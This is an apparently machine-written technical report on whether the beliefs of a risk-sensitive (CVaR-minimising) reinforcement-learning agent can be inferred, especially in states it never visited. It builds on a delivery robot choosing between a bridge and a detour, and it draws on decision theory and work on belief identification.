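# Inferring a risk-sensitive trained agent's beliefs in states it never visited

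## What is a risk-sensitive trained agent, and what does it mean to infer its beliefs?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it so that better-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Most such agents learn to do well on average. A risk-sensitive agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes and accepts a worse average to make them rarer or milder. Someone watching a trained agent of this kind may describe it as they would a person, saying that it expects the short route to be closed or that it is cautious. Inferring the agent's beliefs means recovering the probabilities in such a description, either from what the agent does or from the numbers its neural network computes.

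### A robot, a bridge and a detour

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot leaves a depot and reaches a fork, where it has to choose between a short bridge and a longer road. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and the time of day. The *action* is what the robot does in that state. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For instance, if the robot turns towards the bridge, it may find it clear, crowded or blocked. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

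The *return* is the total of the rewards or losses from a run through the city under some policy, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones. This report uses losses from here on, so the robot's return is the number of minutes it takes, and lower is better. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, and flipping the sign converts one into the other.

The detour always takes 22 minutes. The bridge is a gamble:

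| What the robot finds | Probability | Loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear bridge | 0.80 | 10 |
| Crowded bridge | 0.15 | 20 |
| Blocked bridge, robot turns back | 0.05 | 60 |

On average the bridge costs 14 minutes, so an agent that minimises the average crosses it every time.

The *visited states*, or the support of the data, are the states that occur with positive probability under the policies that ran during training or observation. Training and observation can have different supports. Suppose a robot tried the bridge a thousand times in training and then settled on the detour. The bridge is in the training support, but a person who watches only the trained robot never sees the robot on the bridge.

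### Learning a whole distribution

The table is a *return distribution*: it lists the possible totals that follow an action, with their probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning would keep only the number 14. In distributional reinforcement learning the agent learns the distribution itself, by a recursion that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, put at the centre of the subject. Written for losses, it is

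Z(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′),

where the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". Z(s, a) is the random total loss after action a in state s, L(s, a) is the immediate loss, and S′ and A′ are the next state and the action the policy takes there. Chance enters through the immediate loss, through the step to the next state, and through everything that follows from there. If the depot lies three minutes before the fork, and the policy takes the bridge, then the distribution at the depot is the table above with every loss three minutes higher (taking γ as 1). The agent can therefore learn the depot's distribution from its current estimate at the fork, without waiting for the end of each trip.

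A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so the network has to output a finite summary. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) had the network output N numbers for each state and action, each with weight 1/N. The numbers estimate quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. With twenty outputs, a perfectly trained robot would have sixteen equal to 10 minutes, three equal to 20 and one equal to 60, which reproduces the table exactly.

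*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) describes how training adjusts these numbers. After each step, the algorithm forms a sample of the total loss by adding the loss just observed to one of the outputs at the next state. The output for the 90% quantile, for example, goes up by 0.9 of a small step if the sample is at or above it, and down by 0.1 of that step if the sample is below it. The increases and decreases balance when nine tenths of the samples lie below the output. According to the paper, engineers have used the method for stratospheric balloon navigation, robotic manipulation and simulated car racing.

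An agent is risk-sensitive when it ranks its actions by some feature of the return distribution other than the average. The early distributional agents were not risk-sensitive, even though they learned the full distribution, because they still chose the action with the best average.

### Choosing by the tail

The usual feature is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. A smaller α means more risk aversion, and α = 1 gives back the ordinary average. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed for portfolios of investments that one can compute it as a minimum,

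CVaR at level α = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α },

where E denotes an average and the minimising c is the loss at which the worst share begins. (They label levels by the complement, so their 95% is an α of 0.05.)

For the bridge at α = 0.10, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 5% in which the robot finds the bridge blocked and another 5% from the crowded cases, so the average is (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.10 = 40 minutes. The crowded outcome has a probability of 0.15, so only part of it is counted. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gave the formula for this split; expected shortfall is another name for CVaR. Splitting the outcome makes the measured risk change continuously with α. Averaging all outcomes of 20 minutes or worse would instead give 30 minutes for every level from just above 5% up to 20%, and the measured risk would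 jump to 60 at smaller levels.

| Level α | CVaR of the bridge | Choice against a 22-minute detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | bridge |
| 0.5 | 18 | bridge |
| 1/3 | 22 | indifferent |
| 0.2 | 30 | detour |
| 0.1 | 40 | detour |
| 0.05 | 60 | detour |

Computing CVaR from a quantile network takes almost no extra work. With twenty outputs and α = 0.1, the agent averages the two largest for each action and takes the action with the smaller average. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) made this more flexible by introducing a network that accepts any quantile level as an input, so the agent can sample levels from only the bad end of the distribution and average the outputs.

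The summary can be too coarse for the tail, though. If the robot's network has ten outputs, the largest one estimates the 95% quantile. Exactly 95% of bridge crossings take 20 minutes or less, so any number between 20 and 60 is a valid estimate, and the training rule does not, on average, move the output within that range. Rowland and colleagues note that the method may have several resting points. At α = 0.1, the robot's action depends on where the output settles, because the detour takes 22 minutes. After the same experience, one network's output could settle at 21, so the robot would cross, while another's could settle at 50, so the robot would take the detour.

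An agent that ranks actions by CVaR afresh in each state can fail to minimise CVaR over the whole trip. Lim and Malik (2022) proved this with small counterexamples in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. One of them, with numbers filled in and rewards turned into losses, has α = 0.3. With probability one half, the trip ends without delay. Otherwise, the robot must choose between a certain delay of 99 minutes and a coin toss between 0 and 100. At that moment, the worst 30% of coin-toss outcomes are all 100-minute delays, so the robot takes the certain 99. Measured from the start of the trip, choosing the coin toss gives only a one-in-four chance of a 100-minute delay, and the CVaR of the whole trip is about 83 minutes, compared with 99 for the policy the robot follows.

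Moghimi and Ku (2025) observe in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that agents that rank by CVaR in each state are nevertheless common, partly because they are simple to build. An agent that minimises CVaR over the whole trip may need to remember the loss it has accumulated. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites several proofs that policies based only on the current state are not enough for this. The standard remedy is to add the running total to the state. The agent's caution then changes along the way, in a direction that is hard to guess. Lim and Malik describe an agent that can take more risk after a good start, while Moghimi and Ku describe one that becomes more careful. An observer who fits a single level α to every choice is assuming that the agent ranks by CVaR in each state.

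### What "the agent's belief" can mean

The most literal candidate is the return distribution that the network outputs. An observer with access to the network can read it directly. For the bridge, one output in twenty is 60 minutes. This is a belief about totals and contains no information about bridges or crowds. It also doesn't measure how sure the agent is. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues warn that the learned distribution represents randomness in the returns and is not designed to capture uncertainty about the estimate. A robot can have a narrow distribution for a street, with all twenty outputs at 15 minutes, whether it has driven there every day or never.

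A second candidate is the set of transition probabilities under which the network's outputs would satisfy the recursion. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm, P-learning, for finding such probabilities when the agent learns averages. It holds the learned values fixed and adjusts a model of the world until the values fit it as closely as possible. Often many models fit equally well. In a maze with one exit, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the exit, so an observer cannot tell from the values which of two equally distant cells an action leads to. Letcher and colleagues therefore call a model that fits "(one possible) subjective belief" of the agent.

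The bridge's average of 14 minutes likewise fits more than the true probabilities. It also fits a bridge that is crowded 40% of the time and never blocked, and one that is blocked 8% of the time and never crowded. An agent that minimises averages acts identically in all three cases. At α = 0.1, however, the never-blocked bridge has a CVaR of 20 and the never-crowded one a CVaR of 50, so a risk-averse robot should cross the first and avoid the second. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that models that agree with the truth on every average guarantee optimal plans only for agents whose objective depends on the average alone. Models that agree on every return distribution suffice for any attitude to risk.

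Even the full distribution is not enough to recover the transition probabilities. If the robot loses 60 minutes whether a parade or a raised drawbridge stops it, we cannot tell from the outputs at the fork which is more common. Variety in the agent's goals can resolve this ambiguity, because two obstacles that delay deliveries equally may affect another task differently. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world with random transitions, exact average values for a suitable collection of goals, at least as many as there are states, are consistent with only one model. Fewer goals may be enough in practice. On a small grid of four rooms, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them, and twenty when the agent could be teleported.

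The remaining candidate is the *as-if belief*, which can be inferred without access to the network. It is a probability that, if attributed to the agent, makes its choices optimal. Decision theory has long used this "as if" wording. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices obey four axioms behaves as though maximising the average of some utility function. They also recall a later variant by Yaari, in which the chooser behaves as though reweighting the distribution of outcomes, as CVaR does. Both theorems take the probabilities as given and attribute a utility function or a reweighting to the chooser. An observer of a trained agent often wants to assume the losses and the level α instead, and attribute the probabilities.

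Suppose the observer knows that the robot minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 and that the bridge is crowded 15% of the time, and sees the robot take the 22-minute detour. Any probability of a blocked bridge above 0.5% makes that choice optimal. An observer who wrongly assumed the robot was risk-neutral would infer a probability above 21%, mistaking its risk aversion for a belief that the bridge is likely to be blocked. An observer who attributes a probability of 5% to the robot predicts that it will keep taking the detour until the detour takes more than 40 minutes. If roadworks lengthen the detour to 30 minutes and the robot crosses the bridge, either the attributed probability or the assumed α was wrong.

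Attributing an as-if belief to an agent therefore commits the observer to a pattern of choices, including choices not yet seen. It doesn't imply that the network stores a number for that belief. If one robot follows the rule "at the fork, go round" and another simulates a thousand crossings before going round, that single choice supports attributing the same as-if belief to both. The belief may also be wrong about the bridge, and other beliefs may fit the same choice.

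### Ways for a state to be new

A side street is new to the robot if the robot could have turned into it on any day of training but never did. No experience there corrected the network's outputs for the street, though more exploration would have.

If the robot drove across the bridge at night in training but the observer has only daytime logs, the bridge at night is new only to the observer, and the full training logs would fill the gap. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evaluators often lack those logs even when they have the training environment. Their scheme sorts states into on-policy states, which the trained agent meets when it follows its policy; off-policy states, which it could reach by acting differently; and unreachable states. The off-policy group includes both states the agent met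 early in training and states it never met, and an observer without the logs cannot tell them apart.

Other states could not have come up in training at all, such as a fork with a second bridge that the city builds afterwards. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training, and unreachable otherwise. An unreachable state can still be ordinary. Witty and colleagues took an agent trained on the video game Amidar, in which the player fills in line segments on a board, and started it from its usual opening position with one segment already filled in. The game's rules cover that position, but no sequence of moves leads to it, so more exploration could not have helped.

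If a risk-sensitive agent's state includes its running loss, a familiar street is a new state when the agent is running late by an amount it hasn't experienced there. An agent can also know a state well but never have tried one of the actions available there, like a robot that passes the fork every day but has never taken the bridge.

Suppose an observer can see every choice a tail-minimising agent makes in the states it visits, as often as the observer likes, and perhaps the network's outputs as well. These data might uniquely determine the probabilities on which the agent would act in a state it never visits, in which case statisticians call the beliefs identified. They might instead narrow the probabilities to a set of possible values, which is called partial identification, or leave them entirely open. The same problem arises for agents that minimise averages, but it is harder for tail-minimising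 agents because their choices depend on rare outcomes, about which any finite record contains the least information, and because the observer usually has to infer the level α from the same choices as the beliefs.

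## What do the agent's choices reveal in states it does visit?

In the best case for an observer, the robot passes the fork every day, and the observer records every choice and can vary the length of the detour to find the length at which the robot switches routes. This record shows exactly how bad the robot rates the bridge, in minutes. That rating depends on both how likely the robot thinks the bridge is to be blocked and how heavily it weighs bad outcomes, and many combinations of the two give the same rating.

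### Reading beliefs from bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out the method in modern terms. To find the probability someone attaches to an event E, pick a better outcome b and a worse outcome w. Then look for an outcome m such that the person is indifferent between getting m for certain and a gamble that gives b if E happens and w otherwise. If the person maximises the average of a utility function u, both options have the same average utility, so

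p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Neth gives the example of Alice, who values every cent equally. If she will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar when a coin lands heads, her probability of heads is one half. The method requires that she maximise expected utility and that the observer already know her utility function. There must also be enough outcomes between b and w for her to be indifferent between one of them and the bet.

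Bob thinks the coin is fair too, and he also values every cent equally, but he will pay only 10 cents. Ramsey's formula would wrongly give him a probability of 0.1 for heads. Neth describes Bob using philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. In this theory, a risk function r turns probabilities into decision weights, so r(p(E)) replaces p(E) in the formula for a bet with two outcomes. For Bob, r(0.5) = 0.1. An observer can therefore infer r(p(E)) from a betting price, but can't recover p(E) without knowing r.

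Neth uses another of Ramsey's ideas to measure r. Suppose Bob prefers b to w, and does not care whether he gets b on heads and w on tails or the other way round. Then r(p(heads)) = r(p(tails)). If r is strictly increasing, the two probabilities must be equal, so each is one half, however cautious Bob is. The same test works for a lottery with n tickets. If Bob doesn't care which ticket carries the prize, he considers all the tickets equally probable, and any k of them together have probability k/n. The price he would pay for a bet on those k tickets gives r(k/n). Because Neth assumes that r is continuous, repeating this for other fractions determines all of r. The observer can then convert Bob's price for a bet on any other event into a probability.

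Like Ramsey's method, this repair still requires a known utility function and a rich supply of outcomes. It also requires lotteries that Bob considers fair, with as many tickets as the observer likes, which Neth admits is an idealisation. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, by Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, shows how to do without a known utility function. Its method requires that an outcome midway between two others in bets on one event is also midway between them in bets on a different event. However, the "beliefs" it recovers need not add up to one, as probabilities must, and for Bob they would be decision weights.

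### What the tail hides

A robot that minimises CVaR has a risk function as well, but part of it is flat. Take a gamble that costs 1 if E happens and nothing otherwise, and let p be the probability the robot attaches to E. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the quantity to minimise for c between 0 and 1 is

c + p(1 − c)/α = p/α + c(1 − p/α).

This is a straight line in c. If p is below α, the line slopes upwards, and the minimum is p/α, at c = 0. If p is above α, it slopes downwards, and the minimum is 1, at c = 1. Values of c outside this range never do better. The robot therefore rates the gamble at

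min(1, p/α).

At α = 0.1, a 2% chance of losing 1 is as bad as a certain loss of 0.2, and a 5% chance is as bad as a certain loss of 0.5. Any chance of 10% or more is as bad as a certain loss of 1. The robot would give up as much to avoid a 10% chance of the loss as to avoid a 90% chance, so its choices carry information about p only when p is below α, and even then they reveal only the ratio p/α.

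The coin test fails for this robot. It rates a loss on E at min(1, p/0.1) and a loss on not-E at min(1, (1 − p)/0.1). Both equal 1 for every p from 0.1 to 0.9, so the robot is indifferent between the two bets whatever probability in that range it assigns to E. In Neth's notation, the weight of a good outcome with probability q is max(0, 1 − (1 − q)/α), which at α = 0.1 is zero for every q up to 0.9. This function is continuous and runs from 0 to 1, as Neth requires, but it is not strictly increasing, so equal weights don't imply equal probabilities. The lottery test fails too, because the robot can believe that one ticket wins 80% of the time and still be indifferent to which ticket carries the prize.

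The coin test does work for milder risk aversion. At α = 0.5 or above, the robot is indifferent between the two bets only when p is one half.

Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability*, derive probabilities from exchanges of this kind without restricting the agent's attitude to risk. If a robot at α = 0.1 believes E has probability 0.3, exchanging E and not-E would suggest a probability of one half. One half is valid as an as-if belief because it makes the robot's choices optimal for every gamble that depends only on whether E happens. Any other number from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.3, does the same.

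It helps to put a loss, instead of a prize, on a single ticket. The robot rates a loss of 1 on ticket i at p(i)/α, provided that p(i) is below α. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the ratings add up to 1/α. With twenty equally probable tickets and α = 0.1, each rating is 0.5 and they add up to 10. The observer can calculate α from the total and then each ticket's probability from its rating, even if the lottery isn't fair. If an event E is more probable than α, the observer can divide it into less probable events, such as "E happens and ticket 7 comes up", and add up their probabilities.

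For this, there must be more than 1/α of these small events, and the observer must be able to attach a loss to each one separately. Financial markets come close to allowing this. Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, derive conditions under which an investor's purchases, as prices and initial wealth vary, identify both beliefs and attitudes to risk. At the fork, the observer can change the length of the detour, but the city determines the loss from a blocked bridge, and nobody offers the robot a bet on the combination of a blocked bridge and ticket 7.

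### A worst case over many probabilities

There is a second way to write CVaR, known as its dual form, and it explains why belief and caution are so hard to separate. As Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state it,

CVaR at level α = the maximum of Σ q(i) L(i) over all distributions q with q(i) ≤ p(i)/α for every outcome i.

Here L(i) is the loss in outcome i, p(i) is the agent's probability for that outcome before any reweighting, and the *risk envelope* is the set of permitted distributions q. We can picture an opponent who chooses q to maximize the average loss, but who can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α.

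The original bridge was clear 80% of the time, crowded 15% and blocked 5%. Against a robot at α = 0.1, an opponent can raise the probability of a block to 0.5 and must give the rest to the next worst outcome, a crowded bridge. The average time is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, the same figure found earlier by averaging the worst tenth. A robot that minimised average time and believed the bridge was blocked half the time and crowded the other half would make the same choice between this bridge and any detour.

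If an observer treats a risk-averse agent as risk-neutral, the probabilities the observer infers are what economists call the agent's *risk-neutral probabilities*. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, define them for an expected-utility maximiser as proportional to the believed probability of a state multiplied by the value of an extra dollar there. Citing a 1988 result by Kadane and Winkler, they note that the standard ways of eliciting beliefs with monetary bets measure these products rather than the beliefs. With CVaR, the worst-case probabilities also depend on the gamble. If a clear bridge became the worst outcome, the opponent would shift all the probability to it, and the observer's "blocked half the time" would not help predict the robot's choice.

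Chow and colleagues also extended the dual form from a single gamble to a whole trip. They proved that the CVaR of the total loss equals the highest average loss an opponent can cause by altering the transition probabilities at each step, if the factors by which it raises them along any route multiply to at most 1/α. At α = 0.1 this limit is 10, so an opponent who makes a closure five times as likely at one junction can at most double the probability of the next mishap. An agent that is cautious about probabilities it knows well can therefore make all the same choices as one that minimises average loss but guards against errors in its own model.

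Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, who estimate such envelopes from the way people drive, use this double reading deliberately. They start from a theorem by Artzner and colleagues about *coherent* risk measures, the family to which CVaR belongs. A coherent measure satisfies four conditions:

- A loss that is never larger than another is never riskier.
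- Adding a fixed loss raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling a loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

According to the theorem, every such measure is a worst-case average over some set of distributions.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with Ellsberg's two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether red or black wins. No single probability of red in the unknown urn fits both choices, but a set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 does if people judge each bet by its worst case. An observer who infers such a set from an agent's choices cannot tell from the set alone whether the agent is unsure of the probabilities or sure of them and cautious.

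### Three robots that choose alike

To see how far this goes, simplify the bridge. A clear crossing now costs nothing and a blocked one costs an hour, so the robot rates the bridge at 60 × p/α minutes as long as p is no greater than α. Three robots with quite different beliefs give it the same rating:

| Believed probability of a block | Level α | Rating of the bridge (minutes) | Probabilities of a block in the risk envelope |
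|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 12 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 12 | 0.2 only |

All of them cross when the detour takes more than 12 minutes and go round when it takes less. Watching for longer doesn't distinguish them, and neither does changing the length of the delay, because that changes all three ratings in proportion. Any other pair with p/α = 0.2 would also fit. Even with unlimited data from this state, the robot's probability of a block is therefore only partially identified. An observer who doesn't know α can conclude only that the probability is at most 0.2, because α cannot exceed 1.

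The robots at α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 have the same envelope, so they agree on every gamble that depends only on whether the bridge is blocked. A gamble that loses an hour when the bridge is clear would distinguish the risk-neutral robot, which would rate that loss at 48 minutes, while the other two would rate it at 60. The robots can also choose differently in a new state that offers a different kind of gamble.

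A lottery with known odds would distinguish the robots at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Faced with a 10% chance of losing an hour, they would give ratings of 24, 12 and 6 minutes, respectively. Once the observer knew a robot's α, its rating of the bridge would reveal its belief. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses the same idea to study language models' decisions. Choices under uncertainty alone only weakly determined the model's beliefs and utilities, so the paper added lotteries with stated probabilities, which involve the utilities but not the beliefs. This method needs at least as many sufficiently different lotteries as there are utilities to find.

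A language model can read the lottery's odds, but the robot would have to learn them by playing. To infer another of the robot's beliefs, the observer would have to assume that its beliefs about the odds were correct.

Checking the choices for consistency won't distinguish between the three robots either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) tests language models with a condition from Echenique and Saito. A finite set of choices satisfies it exactly when one belief and one utility function that isn't risk-loving can together explain every choice. If a model passes, its choices fit at least one such pair, and they may fit many.

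Risk aversion tends to make an agent's choices less informative about its beliefs. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) proves, for agents that maximise expected utility, that if some belief could explain a sequence of actions by a less risk-averse agent, some belief could also explain the same sequence by a more risk-averse one. An observer can therefore rule out fewer sequences when the agent is more risk-averse.

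An observer can also misjudge an agent's risk aversion when the agent has options the observer doesn't know about. A robot may risk crossing the bridge because it can sometimes call a tow truck if it gets stuck. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) shows that expected-utility maximisers with hidden fallbacks look less risk-averse than they are, so the risk aversion an observer measures is only a lower bound. In one of its examples, the observer can learn nothing from the agent's choices about how good the fallbacks are.

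Choices are more useful for refuting a belief obtained in some other way, such as by asking a language model to state it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from the fact that if an agent acts on its stated belief, its mix of actions across cases with the same stated belief should not depend on anything else about the situation. It proves that risk aversion cannot explain a violation of this condition, even when the agent distorts probabilities, as long as the situation affects the agent's evaluation only through the belief. The proof covers a robot with a fixed α but not one whose caution changes with its running loss, because that robot could act differently on two trips with the same belief about the bridge.

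### When a minute does not always count the same

All the methods so far assume that a loss matters equally in every state of the world. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives an example in which it doesn't. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and an economist wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is risk-neutral about money and indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must put the chance of recovery at 90%. But she may have much more use for money if he recovers, in which case she would be reluctant to pay the premium even if she thought recovery unlikely.

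The problem arises for any expected-utility maximiser, which values an option by summing probability times utility over the states. Halving the probability of one state and doubling the utility of every outcome in it, with offsetting adjustments in the other states, leaves every sum unchanged. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) applies this to someone who passes Ramsey's coin test. Their choices fit a probability of one half for E, but they also fit a probability of one third if outcomes matter twice as much when E happens. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory grounds subjective probability in choices, conceded to a correspondent that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

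It arises for the robot too. The risk-neutral robot in the table switches routes when the detour takes 12 minutes because it believes that the probability of a block is 0.2. A robot that believes 0.1 would switch at the same point if minutes counted 2.25 times as much on days when the bridge is blocked, perhaps because its deliveries are more urgent in bad weather. Both routes would then average 13.5 weighted minutes. An engineer who wrote the robot's loss function can check whether training weighted those minutes differently, but most other observers have to guess.

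Economists have been trying to solve this problem since the 1960s. Jacques Drèze's solution relies on agents that can influence which state occurs. Such an agent's options differ in both the state probabilities they produce and their payoffs, so no single adjustment of the utilities can compensate for a wrong belief in all of them. Edi Karni proposed a mechanism in which the rewards grow until they outweigh the agent's other interests. Tsakas objects that this mechanism requires either enormous payments or hypothetical choices.

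Baccelli points out that agents which judge options by a worst case over a set of probabilities are less exposed to the problem. Their worst-case probabilities already change from option to option, as Drèze's do, even if the agents can't influence events. If the set contains at least as many sufficiently different distributions as there are states, only one set fits the choices. The proof excludes utilities that depend on the option chosen as well as the state, and it assumes that every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability. A robot at α = 0.1 violates the second condition because its worst case for the original bridge gave a clear crossing zero probability. Baccelli warns that even a unique set mixes beliefs with aversion to uncertainty. Robots at α = 0.25 and α = 0.5 with the same envelope are an example.

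### Asking about something else

Tsakas's solution is to ask about a *proxy*, a second uncertain event that the agent has no stake in once the state is known. In the example, the husband joins a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. The economist can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks he is to have got the drug, given that he recovers and given that he doesn't.

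Suppose her answers are 80% and 40%. Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be 50%, so if x is her probability that he recovers, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, and x = 0.25. That figure allows for the possibility that the drug helps. Her belief before the trial came up is her probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo. Recovery and placebo together have probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the placebo has probability 0.5, so her original belief was 0.05/0.5 = 10%. Her insurance decision had suggested 90%. Both figures fit that decision, but with the lower one a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

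The method requires four conditions: the wife has no stake in the treatment once the outcome is known; she learns nothing about his chances from the placebo; her probability of his getting the drug matches the announced 50%; and she believes that the treatment and the outcome are related. If the first condition holds, an economist can use bets to test the fourth. The other three are assumptions, but an economist who finds them implausible for one proxy can look for another. Tsakas compares this to choosing an instrumental variable in statistics.

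Tsakas also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and the flat part of the CVaR rating is a problem here too. Suppose the proxy for the bridge is a warning lamp that is lit on half of all days, and the robot, at α = 0.1, believes the bridge is clear on 95% of days. The observer needs to know how often the robot thinks the lamp is lit when the bridge is clear. If the robot thinks it is lit on about half of those days, losses on "clear and lit" and "clear and unlit" each have a probability of nearly 0.5. Both probabilities are far above α, so the robot rates both at the full loss. It would give the same ratings if it thought the lamp was lit on only a fifth of clear days.

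How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. Tsakas notes that an economist forecasting only the wife's insurance decisions can safely use the 90% figure, because every pair of beliefs and utilities that fits those decisions gives the same forecasts about them. But the economist needs to know what she actually believes to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

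## Why do those choices leave unvisited states open?

Suppose a flood has destroyed the bridge, and a side street leads from the fork to a small square, where the robot would have to turn left or right to reach its customer. The robot takes the 22-minute detour every day and has never entered the side street. One morning roadworks close the detour, so the robot has to go through the square. The observer has a complete record of its choices at the fork and wants to know which way it will turn there in the square.

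The record fits a belief that the trip takes 40 minutes with a left turn at the square and 50 with a right turn, but it fits a belief with the two figures swapped equally well. Under either belief, the robot rates the side street at 40 minutes and takes the detour. At the square, however, it would turn left under the first belief and right under the second. Lengthening the detour doesn't help, because the robot keeps choosing it until it takes more than 40 minutes, and then the robot drives into the side street and the square is no longer an unvisited state.

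### Changing a belief without changing a choice

The same construction works for any agent that ranks its actions by CVaR in each state:

1. Start with any belief about the effects of actions, and any level α, that together make the observed policy optimal.
2. Keep the belief as it is in visited states and change it only in unvisited ones.
3. Choose the change so that, whatever the agent does in an unvisited state, the losses it expects from there on are at least as bad as before.
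4. Compare the ratings in each visited state. The chosen action keeps its rating, because the agent never reaches a state where the belief changed as long as it follows its policy. A rejected action's rating stays the same or goes up, because CVaR never falls when losses grow. The agent therefore makes the same choice as before.

Step 3 is stricter than it needs to be. The robot would still take the detour if it expected the side street to take 25 minutes, and would change its choice only if it expected less than 22. If no action in a visited state leads to the unvisited one, as with a bridge that the city hasn't built yet, step 3 is unnecessary because any belief about the unvisited state is consistent with the robot's choices.

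The argument has four premises:

- The observer has only the agent's choices, and only those in visited states. The network's outputs for the square would be additional evidence.
- The agent believes that its own policy never leads to an unvisited state. If the robot thought that the detour sometimes ended in the square, a new belief about the square would change its rating of the detour. A *grounded* agent, whose beliefs about the effects of its actions match the facts in the training environment, satisfies this premise.
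- The agent's beliefs about unvisited states can change while its beliefs about visited states stay the same.
- Worse outcomes never improve an action's rating.

None of these concerns α, so the argument also applies to a risk-neutral agent. But risk aversion widens the range of beliefs that fit the agent's choices. At the original bridge, a robot at α = 0.1 stayed on the detour if it believed the probability of a block was above 0.5%, while a risk-neutral robot did so only above 21%. So when a very cautious robot avoids the side street, the observer learns little more than that the robot doesn't think the street is perfectly safe.

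### A forecast that all three robots accept

Knowing the agent's belief about the new state isn't enough either if the observer doesn't know α. Suppose the three robots that all rated the simplified bridge at 12 minutes are moved to a district with another bridge of the same kind, which takes no time to cross when clear and an hour when blocked. The forecast probability of a block is 30%, and all three robots accept it.

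| Level α | Old bridge (minutes) | New bridge (minutes) | Choice against a 30-minute detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 60 | detour |
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | detour |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | bridge |

At the old bridge, the more cautious robots thought a block was less likely, which exactly offset their caution. The forecast gives all of them the same probability, so their difference in caution becomes visible. A 45-minute detour would also make the first two robots choose differently. Since any α up to 1 fits the old record, the observer can conclude only that a robot with this record will rate the new bridge at between 18 and 60 minutes.

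### Avoidance and missing evidence

A robot that wrongly believes a side street is usually blocked will keep taking the detour and never find out that the street is always clear. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the same situation in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone plays this way. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently, because no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

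Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such a false belief a "superstition". In one of their examples, an international agency sets policy for two countries and has both grant monopolies to a foreign investor. A unit of investment is worth 3 to the country and the investor together under a monopoly, and 4 under competition. Now and then one government refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts all its money into the other country. The agency's economists see that countries without monopolies get no investment, so they recommend keeping the monopolies. The two governments never refuse at the same time, so the economists never see that the investor would then invest in both countries anyway and each would do better.

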